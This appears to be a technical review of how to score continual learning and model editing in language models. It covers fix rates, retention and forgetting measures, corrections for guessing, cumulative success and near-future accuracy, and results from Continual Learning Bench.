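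*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) reports a reliability of 1.00 for GRACE after 1,000 ZsRE edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on Mistral-7B. Yang and colleagues found about 3% in the corresponding test on Llama-3-8b and Mistral-7b under realistic marking. Generous marking alone does not explain the difference, because their usual marking gave only 26% and 35%. The settings or the timing of the tests presumably differed too. Reliability figures from different papers are not safe to compare, even when the method and benchmark have the same names.

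Teacher forcing is even less informative for models that reason before answering. *CRANE* (2026), which studies such models with image inputs, describes cases of "spurious success", where teacher forcing indicates a fix but the model's reasoning contradicts the new fact. Its stricter score requires both the correct answer and reasoning that relies on the correction. Error fixing requires only the correct answer, since that is what the user needs, but a correct answer without such reasoning may be more fragile. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses free generation throughout and allows a reasoning model 1,024 tokens, compared with 50 for an ordinary one.

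Plain fine-tuning may also work better than earlier studies suggested. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that it did badly in those studies because researchers trained on each correction to completion before starting the next. Going through all the corrections repeatedly in small batches worked much better, and continued to work over 100,000 edits. A company could easily train this way each night on the errors it collected that day.

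### Choosing a marking procedure

The company should test corrections using the live service's prompt and let the model write freely until it stops by itself. A length limit is still necessary, but it should suit the kind of answer. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* warns that many editing benchmarks have correct answers of fewer than five tokens but let the model write up to 512, and that judging such long outputs introduces its own bias.

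Exact matching takes little compute but rejects correct answers that use synonyms or a different format, so a language model is usually the better judge. The judge needs written rules for awkward cases. The rules in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) accept a correct answer that comes late in the output, and in one example they accept "the Indian subcontinent" for India. The judge in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) must give a short reason before its score and choose the lower score when unsure. One reply there got zero because the model gave the corrected fact and then retracted it. Both policies may be reasonable, but they could produce quite different fix rates from the same outputs.

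Staff should also mark a sample by hand and compare their marks with the judge's. If the judge accepts one wrong answer in ten and makes no other mistakes, a method that fixes half of its errors will appear to fix 55%.

The same procedure must list the errors and check the fixes. If exact matching produces the list and a lenient judge does the retest, some errors will count as fixed even though the answer never changed. Random sampling during generation has a similar effect, because a model may get a question right on the second try by luck. Retesting the old model as well can detect both problems. It should score zero, and any higher score shows how much the retest overstates the number of fixes.

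Finally, evaluators should test the model on the same questions again after further updates, because later training can erase a correction that passed an immediate test.

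## Scoring whether earlier correct answers are kept

An update that fixes last night's errors can still leave the service worse off if it breaks answers that used to be right. Lin and colleagues check for this with two scores, where D is the upstream data and Q(i) is the i-th episode:

- **Upstream knowledge retention:** UKR(t) = Acc(f(t), D)
- **Online knowledge retention:** OKR(t) = Acc(f(t), Q(1) ∪ … ∪ Q(t−1))

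Despite their names, both are ordinary accuracy figures, calculated without regard to the model's earlier answers. The frozen model cannot forget anything, but it scores well below 100% on both because it has always got some of the questions wrong.

UKR therefore means little without the frozen model's score for comparison, and even a matching score does not prove that the updated model kept every correct answer. MaxLoss, a replay method that retrains on the stored examples the model does worst on after a trial update, finished at 80.66%, which Lin and colleagues describe as slightly better than the frozen model's 80.27%. But the final retention scores of all their stream methods are whole multiples of 1/512, which would almost never happen with averages over 40 runs, so each score probably reflects a single test of 512 questions. If so, the two models differ by only two correct answers,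 and the updated one could have lost 30 and gained 32.

The replay methods also retrain the model on examples from D. The test questions are sampled from D too, so the model may be tested on some questions it has just been trained on. A company can avoid this by reserving a few hundred upstream questions for testing and never replaying them.

### Original answers and fixes

OKR mixes queries that the service answered correctly at first with queries that it got wrong and then learned from a correction. Suppose the service answered 450 of 1,000 past queries correctly at first, and updates then fixed the other 550.

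| Past queries | Number | Right today | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on arrival | 450 | 420 | 93% |
| Wrong on arrival, then fixed | 550 | 440 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |

OKR is 86%, but the model kept 93% of its original correct answers and only 80% of its fixes. Another model could keep 330 original answers (73%) and 530 fixes (96%) and also score 86%. The first model mostly loses fixes, so replaying more past errors might help. The second mostly loses answers that were correct from the start, which is arguably worse because nobody had reason to monitor those questions.

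Lin and colleagues observed both kinds of loss but did not report them separately. By the end of the stream, plain fine-tuning had answered 53.5% of queries correctly on arrival, and its OKR was 77.7%. Given these figures, it could have kept anywhere from 58% to 100% of the answers that were correct on arrival.

A real log has a third group, the errors that the update failed to fix. These belong in the error-fixing score, so the share of fixes kept should count only fixes that initially worked.

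OKR also becomes less sensitive as the stream grows. With 64 queries per episode, an update that breaks 13 old answers lowers OKR by ten points at episode 3 but by only 0.2 points at episode 100. A nightly count of newly broken answers does not have this problem.

### Retain rates and locality

Model editing has its own retention scores. *Transformer-Patcher*, whose method adds one neuron to the network for each misclassification or wrongly generated token, defines three of them, all calculated after the last edit:

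- **Edit retain rate:** the share of all edited questions that the final model answers correctly. (The printed formula divides by the number of edits twice, which must be a slip.)
- **Train retain rate:** the number of training examples that the final model gets right, divided by the number that the original model got right.
- **Test retain rate:** the same ratio for test examples that neither the original training nor the edits used.

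"Locality" can mean two things. In *Transformer-Patcher*, it means that the edited model stays accurate on unrelated inputs. Elsewhere, as in the GRACE results above, it means the share of answers to unrelated inputs that stay the same, whether or not they were right.

| Measure | Questions | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| UKR | Upstream training data | Correct answers |
| OKR | All earlier episodes | Correct answers |
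| Edit retain rate | All past edits | Correct answers |
| Train and test retain rates | Training sample, unseen test set | Correct answers, relative to the original model's score |
| Locality as accuracy | Unrelated inputs | Correct answers |
| Locality as sameness | Unrelated inputs | The earlier model's answers |

The standards can give different results when the earlier model was wrong. If an update happens to correct an unrelated error, accuracy rises but sameness falls. Replacing one wrong answer with another also lowers sameness, but leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy is the better guide to whether users are worse off. But sameness can be measured without an answer key, so a company could compare the old and new models on thousands of unlabelled queries and have staff check only the answers that changed.

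### Ratios, differences and missing baselines

A ratio can hide the size of a loss. *Transformer-Patcher* reports test retain rates for SERA, an editor that keeps corrections in a separate memory, of 0.901 on question answering and 0.916 on fact-checking. The original models scored 23.1% and 76.9% on those tests, so accuracy fell by 2.3 points on question answering and 6.5 points on fact-checking. The fact-checking model would therefore make nearly three times as many additional errors, despite its slightly higher retain rate. The drop in points doesn't show the relative loss, which for question answering was a tenth of the model's original accuracy. The simplest solution is to report accuracy before and after editing, so that readers can work out both the ratio and the difference.

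Retain rates on training and test data are also net figures. Fine-tuning with a penalty for changed outputs had a test retain rate of 1.011 on fact-checking, so it gained more correct answers than it lost. All of its corrections worked at first, but its edit retain rate was 0.49, so it later lost about half of them. The edit retain rate depends on the number of edits in a run. On question answering, the same method kept 39% of its corrections in runs of about 140 edits and 14% in a run of 2,821.

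Leaving out the original model's score can make an editing method look better or worse than it is. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that score for every model edited. Its method, NAS, stops repeated edits from inflating the weights. After roughly 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, NAS scored 60.4% for specificity (another name for locality) on CounterFact, the highest of any editor on that benchmark, and 32.2% on ZsRE. The unedited model scored 89.8% and 32.1%, so specificity fell by 29 points on CounterFact but did not fall on ZsRE, where the score after editing looks much worse.

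Another reason the CounterFact figures are worse than they look is that the test only checks which of two answers the model gives the higher probability, so even a ruined model gets about half of the questions right. In the same experiment, MEMIT scored 49.1% on CounterFact but only 0.2% on ZsRE, where a model is much less likely to be right by chance.

### Counting flips

Net figures cannot show how many answers an update broke, but comparing the two models question by question can. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for doing this because facts are not interchangeable: remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Each question has one of four outcomes:

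| Before | After | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Retention |
| Right | Wrong | Forgetting |
| Wrong | Right | Backward transfer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Non-acquisition |

Forgetting, F, is the number of right-to-wrong flips divided by all N questions, and backward transfer, BT, is the number of wrong-to-right flips divided by N. (In older work on task sequences, backward transfer is the net change on earlier tasks, so it can be negative.) The two are related to accuracy by a simple identity:

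F − BT = accuracy before − accuracy after

The change in accuracy gives only the difference between BT and F, so a model with no change in accuracy could have F and BT of 1% each or 15% each. Because F is a share of all questions, it understates the share of earlier correct answers that the model lost. A model that was 80% accurate and has an F of 8% lost one in ten of its correct answers.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

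On a multiple-choice test, some flips are only luck. A model may guess correctly before an update and incorrectly after it, without having known the answer either time. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the two accuracies and the number of options, k:

1. Assume that the model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. Let s be the share it knows and a its accuracy.
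2. It guesses on the remaining 1 − s. A fraction 1/k of those guesses are right, so lucky answers make up x = (1 − s)/k of the test.
3. All its wrong answers are failed guesses, so 1 − a = (1 − s)(k − 1)/k. Combining this with step 2 gives x = (1 − a)/(k − 1).
4. A right-to-wrong flip by luck needs a lucky guess before the update and a wrong answer after it. If these are independent, the expected share is F(chance) = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after).
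5. Corrected forgetting is F − F(chance), or zero if that is negative.

The same reasoning for flips in the other direction gives the same amount to subtract from BT. The correction therefore lowers both figures but leaves the difference between them unchanged, unless one of them reaches zero.

Harmon and colleagues illustrate this with a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. Before the update, lucky answers make up 0.20/3 = 6.7% of the test. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 0.30 gives 2%, and subtracting that from raw forgetting gives corrected forgetting of 8%. The paper and its 2025 version both give "about 6%", which does not follow from the formula. The example also assumes that no wrong answer became correct, since raw forgetting would otherwise exceed 10%.

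The independence assumption applies not only to the luck of each guess but also to which questions the model has to guess on, and a model that does not know an answer before an update usually does not know it afterwards. For example, if a model knows 60% of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest, and an update does not change what it knows, its expected accuracy is 70% both times. Lucky guesses become wrong ones on 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5% of the questions, but the formula subtracts only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. The other 4.5% would wrongly count as forgetting.

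Real models also depart from the assumption in the other direction. They often repeat the same guess, so there are fewer lucky flips to subtract. The two errors may largely cancel. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed one model, Intellect-2, and its corrected forgetting and backward transfer were only 1.3% and 1.4%. They also tried a stricter count, which correlated closely with the corrected score. It uses only questions on which two runs with different random seeds agree, both before and after training.

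Retesting the old model, as in the check on error fixing, requires no assumptions about guessing and also works for free-text answers. If the old model gets a question right on the first run and wrong on the second, the change cannot be due to forgetting. There is therefore reason to suspect that an update caused forgetting only if noticeably more answers go from right to wrong after the update than between the old model's two runs.

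### What item-level counting found

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with the versions they came from on 12 public benchmarks covering about 100 subject areas. An appendix adds six sets of maths problems with free-form answers. They ran every test with at least three random seeds. The table gives corrected percentages for some of the models. The "known before" column shows a model's earlier accuracy minus lucky guesses, (k·a − 1)/(k − 1), which is the most it could have forgotten.

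| Model | Further training | Forgetting | Known before | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.2 | 58.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Large amounts of code | 7.6 | 60.4 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Large amounts of maths | 12.9 | 60.4 | 6.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning, from a base model | 5.4 | 72.3 | 10.3 |
| s1.1 7B | Reasoning, small dataset | 7.7 | 62.1 | 9.1 |
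| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Reasoning about code, large dataset | 17.7 | 62.4 | 6.7 |

Overall, Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting, where moderate means 10% to 20%. Larger models usually forgot less, and training on a narrow range of data usually caused more forgetting than training on a mixture. Averaging the weights of the old and new models did not reliably reduce forgetting, although this method takes little compute and had worked elsewhere.

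The totals still hide large differences between categories. Instruction tuning improved Qwen2.5 7B overall, but the model gained 19.0% and lost 4.2% in maths, while it gained 7.5% and lost 15.0% in general knowledge. A question-answering company would care much more about the general knowledge result.

Some of these losses reflect how the models formatted their answers rather than lost knowledge. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a program, or replied with a number when the test required a letter. Prompting the coding models with worked examples removed much of their apparent forgetting. When Harmon and colleagues had another language model extract the answers, the outliers shrank but the overall trends stayed the same. In a live service, an answer the user cannot find is still a failure. But staff may be able to fix it by changing the prompt, so it is worth reading some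 of the broken answers before retraining.

Studies disagree about whether the training method affects forgetting. Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Retaining by Doing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning consistently caused less forgetting in both Llama and Qwen models, while teaching the new task at least as well. *Retaining by Doing* is probably the better guide to the methods themselves because it compared them directly. Harmon and colleagues compared published models that also differed in their starting points and in the amount and variety of their data.

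### What belongs in the retained set

UKR covers only the task in the upstream data. An update can damage a language model's other abilities without lowering its scores on the usual benchmarks. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and by 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

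CapTrack uses about 14,500 test items from 30 benchmarks to measure what a model can do when well prompted, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions such as keeping to a format or using a tool. In tests on seven models, Thede and colleagues found that forgetting went well beyond factual knowledge, with marked changes in robustness and default behaviour. Training on example responses caused the most forgetting, while training on preferences between pairs of responses caused less and sometimes restored part of what the first kind of training had removed.

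Thede and colleagues stress that some changes are trade-offs rather than losses. Shorter answers, for instance, might suit one service but annoy another's users. The question-answering company probably doesn't need the whole suite, but it should test whatever its users rely on, such as quoting the passage exactly, answering questions in other languages, and reporting when the passage has no answer.

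**Refusals.** If the model can refuse dangerous requests, the retained set should test this even when the training data is harmless. The nightly corrections all pair a question with an answer, so they contain no examples of refusing. CapTrack tests willingness to answer with ordinary problems, harmful requests, and questions that lack necessary information. An evaluator needs the ordinary problems because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests.

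Harmon and colleagues' results suggest that harmless training can affect this area. After learning to reason about programs, Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B lost 14.2% out of a possible 50.0% on questions about safety and truthfulness, and gained 8.6%. This is weak evidence about refusals, because the questions are multiple-choice and include topics such as business ethics and jurisprudence. Some of the loss may also come from the formatting problem described above. To test refusals properly, the company has to send the model harmful requests and read the replies. It should report the result separately, because in an average, a few more correct trivia answers could cancel out a lost refusal.

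**Use of evidence.** A model can also keep its correct answers while changing how it arrives at them, which is sometimes called hidden forgetting. After an update, a model that used to read charts might start answering from the captions. Its accuracy would stay the same until it was tested on charts with missing or wrong captions. To detect this, an evaluator removes or alters one source of evidence at a time and compares which changes affect the answer before the update with which affect it afterward.

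The company can run a simple version of this test by changing the name or date in a passage that answers a question, then asking the question again. A model that still uses the passage will give the new answer, while one that has memorised a correction may give the old one. CapTrack partly covers this by scoring the use of evidence as well as accuracy on HotpotQA questions.

### Answers that go out of date

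Retention scores are valid only if the old answers are still right. Suppose a retained set has 1,000 questions, the old model got all of them right, and 30 of the answers have since changed. A model that has learned the 30 new answers and lost nothing scores 97% against the old key, while the old model scores 100%. With an updated key, the scores are reversed, so an evaluator who did not update the key would reject the better model.

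Relabelling complicates the count of flips, because the old model's answers to those 30 questions were right when it gave them. It is cleaner to exclude these questions from the forgetting count and report separately how many of the new answers the model now gives. Staff also need to relabel or delete them in the replay memory, or the next update will train the old answers back in.

Defining locality as unchanged answers has a related weakness. If a firm appoints a new director, the correct answer to a question about the director's nationality may change too, and a test for unchanged answers would count that update as damage.

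The company has some protection here because its model takes answers from a passage. A stored answer stays correct as long as its question is kept with the original passage. It can become wrong if someone updates the passage but not the answer.

### Forecasting which answers an update will break

Re-asking every old question after every update takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict which answers a model is likely to lose. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tried to do this for BART0 and FLAN-T5, language models with between 400 million and 3 billion parameters. They corrected one error at a time and recorded which of 3,600 upstream examples the model had previously got right but now got wrong. Typically, the model lost between 1% and 10% of its previously correct answers.

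Which earlier answers a correction would break was hard to guess from their subject matter. In one case, correcting a question about types of research broke an example that asked whether two questions about losing weight quickly were duplicates. Before the correction, the model's raw score was −2.23 for "duplicates" and −2.30 for "not". The correction lowered these to −2.63 and −2.56, which flipped the answer. A small change from an unrelated correction can therefore flip an answer with a narrow lead.

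Jin and Ren compared three ways to forecast forgetting. The simplest predicts that examples often forgotten after earlier corrections will be forgotten again. Another predicts how far the change in raw scores will carry over from the corrected question to each old example. The third trains a small model to turn the corrected question and the old example into vectors, then predicts forgetting from their inner product, adjusted for how often the old example is forgotten in general.

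The forecasts were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of predicted losses that happened) with recall (the share of actual losses that the forecast caught). When the whole of BART0 was fine-tuned, the three methods scored 55.8, 57.2 and 67.2. On the large version of FLAN-T5 they scored 48.4, 40.9 and 51.5. The third method was best both times, but on FLAN-T5 it beat the first by only about three points. The first method just counts past breakages, which any company with a log of its updates could do.

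The forecasts were more useful for choosing what to replay. Correcting a series of errors without replay lowered BART0's upstream accuracy by 9.3% relative to its starting value. Replaying random examples reduced the loss to 5.8%, and replaying the examples picked by the third method reduced it to 1.6%. Replaying the examples that the model had actually forgotten reduced it to 0.9%, but finding them takes too much computation to be practical. The replayed examples came from the same pool as the test examples, but Jin and Ren saw the same pattern on separate validation data.

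Sheng and Lu studied new versions of language models instead of single corrections, and concluded in 2026 that no universal signal predicts which answers will regress. Even in Jin and Ren's experiments, forecasts caught a smaller share of the forgotten examples as corrections accumulated, mostly because the model was forgetting more examples. A company could use forecasts to decide which old questions to re-ask first, but it should estimate the overall rate of forgetting from a random sample, which includes the losses the forecasts miss.

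## Scoring success on queries as they arrive

The cumulative success rate measures how often the service gets a question right the first time. Lin and colleagues define it as:

CSR(t) = 1 − (all errors so far) ÷ (all queries so far)

CSR scores each query once, using the answer the model gave before training on it. If the company's model gets 256 of its first 640 questions wrong, its CSR is 60%, and fixing all 256 errors overnight does not change that. The printed formula stops at episode t−1, but it can safely include episode t here because f(t−1) answered those questions before the update.

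Data-stream researchers call this order of events test-then-train, or prequential, evaluation. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) notes that it gives a more pessimistic estimate than testing on held-out data. This is presumably because a model's early mistakes stay in the average.

### A slow-moving average

Suppose the service answers 40% of queries correctly in each of its first 50 episodes. The company then finds a better update method, and the service answers 60% correctly in each of the next 50. The final CSR is 50%, although the service never scored 50% in any single episode. Raising the CSR to 55% would take another 100 episodes at the new level, and raising it to 59% would take 900, or about two and a half years of nightly updates.

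CSR is similarly slow to reflect a drop in success. If success fell back to 40% after episode 100, ten days at that rate would lower CSR only from 50% to 49.1%.

A sliding window averages only the last W episodes. A fading average moves a single running figure part of the way towards each new result: F(t) = λ × F(t−1) + (1 − λ) × (success in episode t). The fading average has an effective memory of 1/(1 − λ) steps, according to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), so λ = 0.9 corresponds to about ten episodes. The table compares the three measures after the improvement from 40% to 60%.

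| Episodes since the improvement | CSR | Window of 10 | Fading average, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 41.8% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| 10 | 43.3% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| 25 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 58.6% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 59.9% |

The window responds fastest here but is noisier than CSR. With 64 questions per episode, its margin of error is about four points over ten episodes, compared with just over one point for CSR after 100 episodes. A window also jumps when an unusual episode drops out of it. If success fell by 50 points for one day, the ten-day figure would fall by five points, then rise by five points ten days later even if current performance hadn't changed. A fading average recovers gradually and doesn't require storing past results.

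### Familiar questions at the start

Familiar questions early in the stream raise CSR, which is why the frozen model's figure averaged 44.95% but ended at 35.44%. A rough calculation shows how large the effect is. If the frozen model gets 80% of familiar questions right, as it does on the upstream data, then a final CSR of 35.4% implies that it gets about 30% of the unfamiliar ones right. These two rates predict an average CSR of 44.8%, very close to the reported figure. They also give an estimate for each stage of the run:

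| Episode | Success in that episode | CSR so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 63% |
| 20 | 37% | 52% |
| 50 | 30% | 40% |
| 100 | 30% | 35% |

The easy start still adds about five points to the frozen model's score after 100 episodes. A sliding window would remove those extra points, but the score would still fall steeply over the first 50 episodes.

The learning systems' scores fell too. Plain fine-tuning averaged 55.93% and ended at 53.48%, but its lead over the frozen model was 11 points on average and 18 at the end. For replay combined with regularisation, the lead was 15 points on average and 22 at the end. The company should therefore plot the lead over the frozen model, preferably in a sliding window, next to the success rate.

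### Repeated labels and near-future accuracy

A model can also do well on the next few queries without learning much, if they resemble the last few. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, showed how serious this problem can be for image classifiers. Online accuracy, the usual score in that field, is close to CSR because it is a running average of the model's accuracy on each new batch of images before it trains on them.

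A "blind" classifier, which predicts the most common label among the last k without using the image, did much better than chance on two streams of photographs ordered by their real timestamps. CGLM has 460,000 Wikimedia Commons pictures of 10,788 landmarks, and CLOC has 39 million Flickr pictures that a model must assign to one of about 700 places. On CGLM, repeating the previous label was right 50% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time. On CLOC, predicting the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time, against 2% for the reported random baseline. These scores are probably high because people upload several photographs of the same place together.

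Hammoud and colleagues then built a network, OverAdapt, to exploit this. It keeps retraining the last layer of a pretrained image model on only the most recent pictures. It reached 82% online accuracy on CGLM, more than 30 points above the best existing method they tested. But by the end of the stream, its accuracy on test images from the whole stream was 5%.

The alternative, near-future accuracy, tests the model on images that arrive S steps later rather than on the next ones. S is the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, because with a larger gap the test data would have drifted further from what the model had just learned. S was 256 images for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. On CGLM, OverAdapt scored about 70 points lower on this measure than when tested on the next images. Networks that trained on random samples of all past images scored about the same on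 both measures and overtook OverAdapt.

Hammoud and colleagues also compared five methods by near-future accuracy. CosineFC, which was designed for offline continual learning, did best with a large computing budget, scoring 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC. It also retained old material well. When each method could make only one update per batch, simple methods did best, and a nearest-neighbour classifier on fixed image features led on CGLM with 29%. The researchers conclude that retaining old information helps a model adapt. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only five methods and two image datasets.

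Later work has repeated the criticism more than it has used near-future accuracy. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) cites the bursts of similar images as one possible reason why accuracy falls when labels arrive late. The survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) lists near-future accuracy among the metrics for online learning, but the measure does not seem to have become standard, and the 2026 agent benchmarks described below use other controls. The underlying idea is older than the measure. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes leaving a gap between training and test data to make them more independent.

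Lin and colleagues' streams are less exposed to this problem, because the algorithm draws questions at random from large pools, so repeating the last answer would almost never work. In a real query log, hundreds of people may ask the same thing for a week after a news event, and a model that has memorised one correction will succeed each time. Those users do get correct answers, so the successes belong in CSR, but they are little evidence of how the model will do on the next topic.

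To separate the two, the company could keep its recent nightly versions and give each day's questions to both the current version and one from several days earlier. If the current version does much better, recent repeats may explain part of its success. A lookup table that returns the stored correction whenever someone repeats a question would serve as the blind classifier.

### Measuring gain in Continual Learning Bench

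Continual Learning Bench (Asawa et al., ICML 2026) separates learning from prior ability by running every system twice, once keeping its experience from one problem to the next and once starting afresh on each problem. The gain is the difference in reward between the two runs on the same problem.

The benchmark has six domains and 301 problems. In each domain, the problems share a hidden structure that a system could not know from its training but can work out as it goes.

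| Domain | Problems | What a system can learn | What changes during the run | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | More channels become active after scans 30 and 60 | Overlap with the true occupied spectrum |
| Software engineering | 19 | Where things are in a codebase and how to test them | A second codebase replaces the first after 9 issues | Fixing the bug in few steps |
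| Disease forecasting | 20 | What affects survival across five biased studies | A new study with new column names every 4 problems | Accuracy beyond the study's own average |
| Database querying | 40 | Table names, units and other conventions | A migration after question 20 | Correct answers with few exploratory queries |
| Poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent changes four times | Profit per hand |
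| Sales forecasting | 12 | Growth rates and price effects | The visible store rotates, and irrelevant columns change | Accuracy of five-year forecasts |

In the database task, for example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products, and a system that remembers this needs fewer queries later. The migration then adds a new price column but leaves the old one in place, so a query based on the old notes still runs but returns outdated prices. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task for realism and for whether experience should help.

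To average across domains, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the headroom, which is the room for improvement above the system's own memoryless score:

normalised gain = (mean reward with memory − mean reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − mean reward without)

On the database task, the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 with memory and 0.205 without. The maximum score is 1, so memory raised the score by 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, a normalised gain of 43.6%. Normalising this way gives more weight to improvements in systems that already score well. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 50%, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as 12.5%.

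### Plain context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and a memory method. "Plain context" keeps the whole history in the model's input for as long as it fits. The notepad lets the model keep its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each problem. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that summarise their history as it grows. The table gives normalised gain in per cent.

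| Model | Plain context | Coding agent | Mem0 | Notepad | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 23.9 | – | 18.2 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | – | – | 9.4 | – |

The best system captured only about a quarter of its headroom, and much of that came from one domain. Its normalised gain, calculated from the raw rewards, was 71% in sales forecasting but averaged 16% in the other five domains, including only 3% in poker and 7% in disease forecasting.

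The results suggest that none of these memory systems reliably improves on keeping the full history. Asawa and colleagues go further and conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. That is right for ACE, which also cost about twice as much per run as the best system, and for the notepad with two of the three models. But Mem0 equalled plain context on gain with GPT-5.4, and the notepad was slightly ahead with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the margins of error are between three and nine points, so the weaker conclusion is safer. The histories here are also fairly short, whereas a service with years of corrections could not fit them all into the context.

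*SCLATE* (2026) tests agents across simulated days. Every form of memory beat having none, but adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that over a long enough period, a badly managed memory can be worse than no memory.

In Continual Learning Bench, for example, five of the 12 systems won less at poker with memory than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad won 115 big blinds (the game's unit of stake) when it kept notes and 317 when it started every hand afresh.

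### Weak baselines and noisy baselines

A high gain can come from a poor starting point. In disease forecasting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the highest gain of all 12 systems but the lowest reward. Its forecasts with memory were worse than predicting the study's average for every group, and its forecasts without memory were even worse. Reports should therefore show the reward and the gain together, as the benchmark's leaderboard does.

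The memoryless score also varies by chance. Asawa and colleagues ran each system with memory five times (except Codex) but without memory only once per domain. They seem to treat the memoryless score as exact, because the margins of error in their domain results are identical for reward and gain. In poker, the memoryless scores of four systems that all used GPT-5.4 ranged from 81 to 142 big blinds, a spread larger than most of the gains in that domain. Different instructions may explain part of the spread, but chance probably explains some of it too.

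*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) handles this better by averaging five memoryless runs for each model and task and comparing every learning method with that same average. Gain therefore ranks the methods in the same order as their raw scores, and a weak baseline can't move a method up the ranking.

Even a reliable gain does not show what produced it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that the run with memory may keep the conversation history, the state of the agent's tools and an external store at once. To find out which of them helped, an evaluator has to remove them one at a time.

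### Stability and plasticity after a change

Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into two parts. They divide each run into stretches between changes in the environment. The first problem in a stretch shows what a system can carry over before it has any feedback on the new conditions, and they call the gain on these problems stability. Gain on all the other problems is plasticity. They weight each part by its share of the problems, so the two add up to the normalised gain:

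- stability = (share of problems that come first in a stretch) × (mean gain on them ÷ headroom)
- plasticity = (share of all other problems) × (mean gain on them ÷ headroom)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the most stable learning, though it adapted less well to new information. Plain context and Claude Code adapted best. ACE, and plain context with GPT-5.4, had almost no stability, which suggests that their gains came mainly from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

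The weights keep stability small, so these results need careful interpretation. Only two of the 40 database questions come first in a stretch, and one of those is the first question of the run, when there is no experience to carry over. The paper's figures also seem inconsistent with its formula. In spectrum monitoring, three of the 90 scans come first in a stretch, which limits stability to about 4%, but the paper reports 13.5% for one system. Reporting the mean gain on each group of problems without the weights would be clearer.

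This kind of stability is also closer to what other researchers call forward transfer than to remembering old answers, because it requires a system to apply old knowledge to new conditions. The poker task could test memory more directly, because two of the opponents return later in the run.

The transcripts show how both kinds of learning fail. In sales forecasting, one agent decided after one round of feedback that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame, and forecast flat sales for five years. After the next round, it decided the opposite and forecast growth of about 16% a year. In disease forecasting, another agent had notes from earlier studies but decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups "don't apply here", and gave all 28 the same estimate.

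### Results for newer models

In late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, although other leaderboards on the same website included much newer models. Its figures differed slightly from the paper's. The top gain was 24.1%, shared by plain context and Claude Code, both with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 22.4% and plain context 18.9%.

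Evidence on newer models comes from a different test, in which agents repeatedly play an obscure card-based board game and take notes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that scores stayed flat over as many as 30 games. Newer models scored higher than older ones, but only because they started from a higher level. Someone looking only at success rates could mistake this difference for learning.

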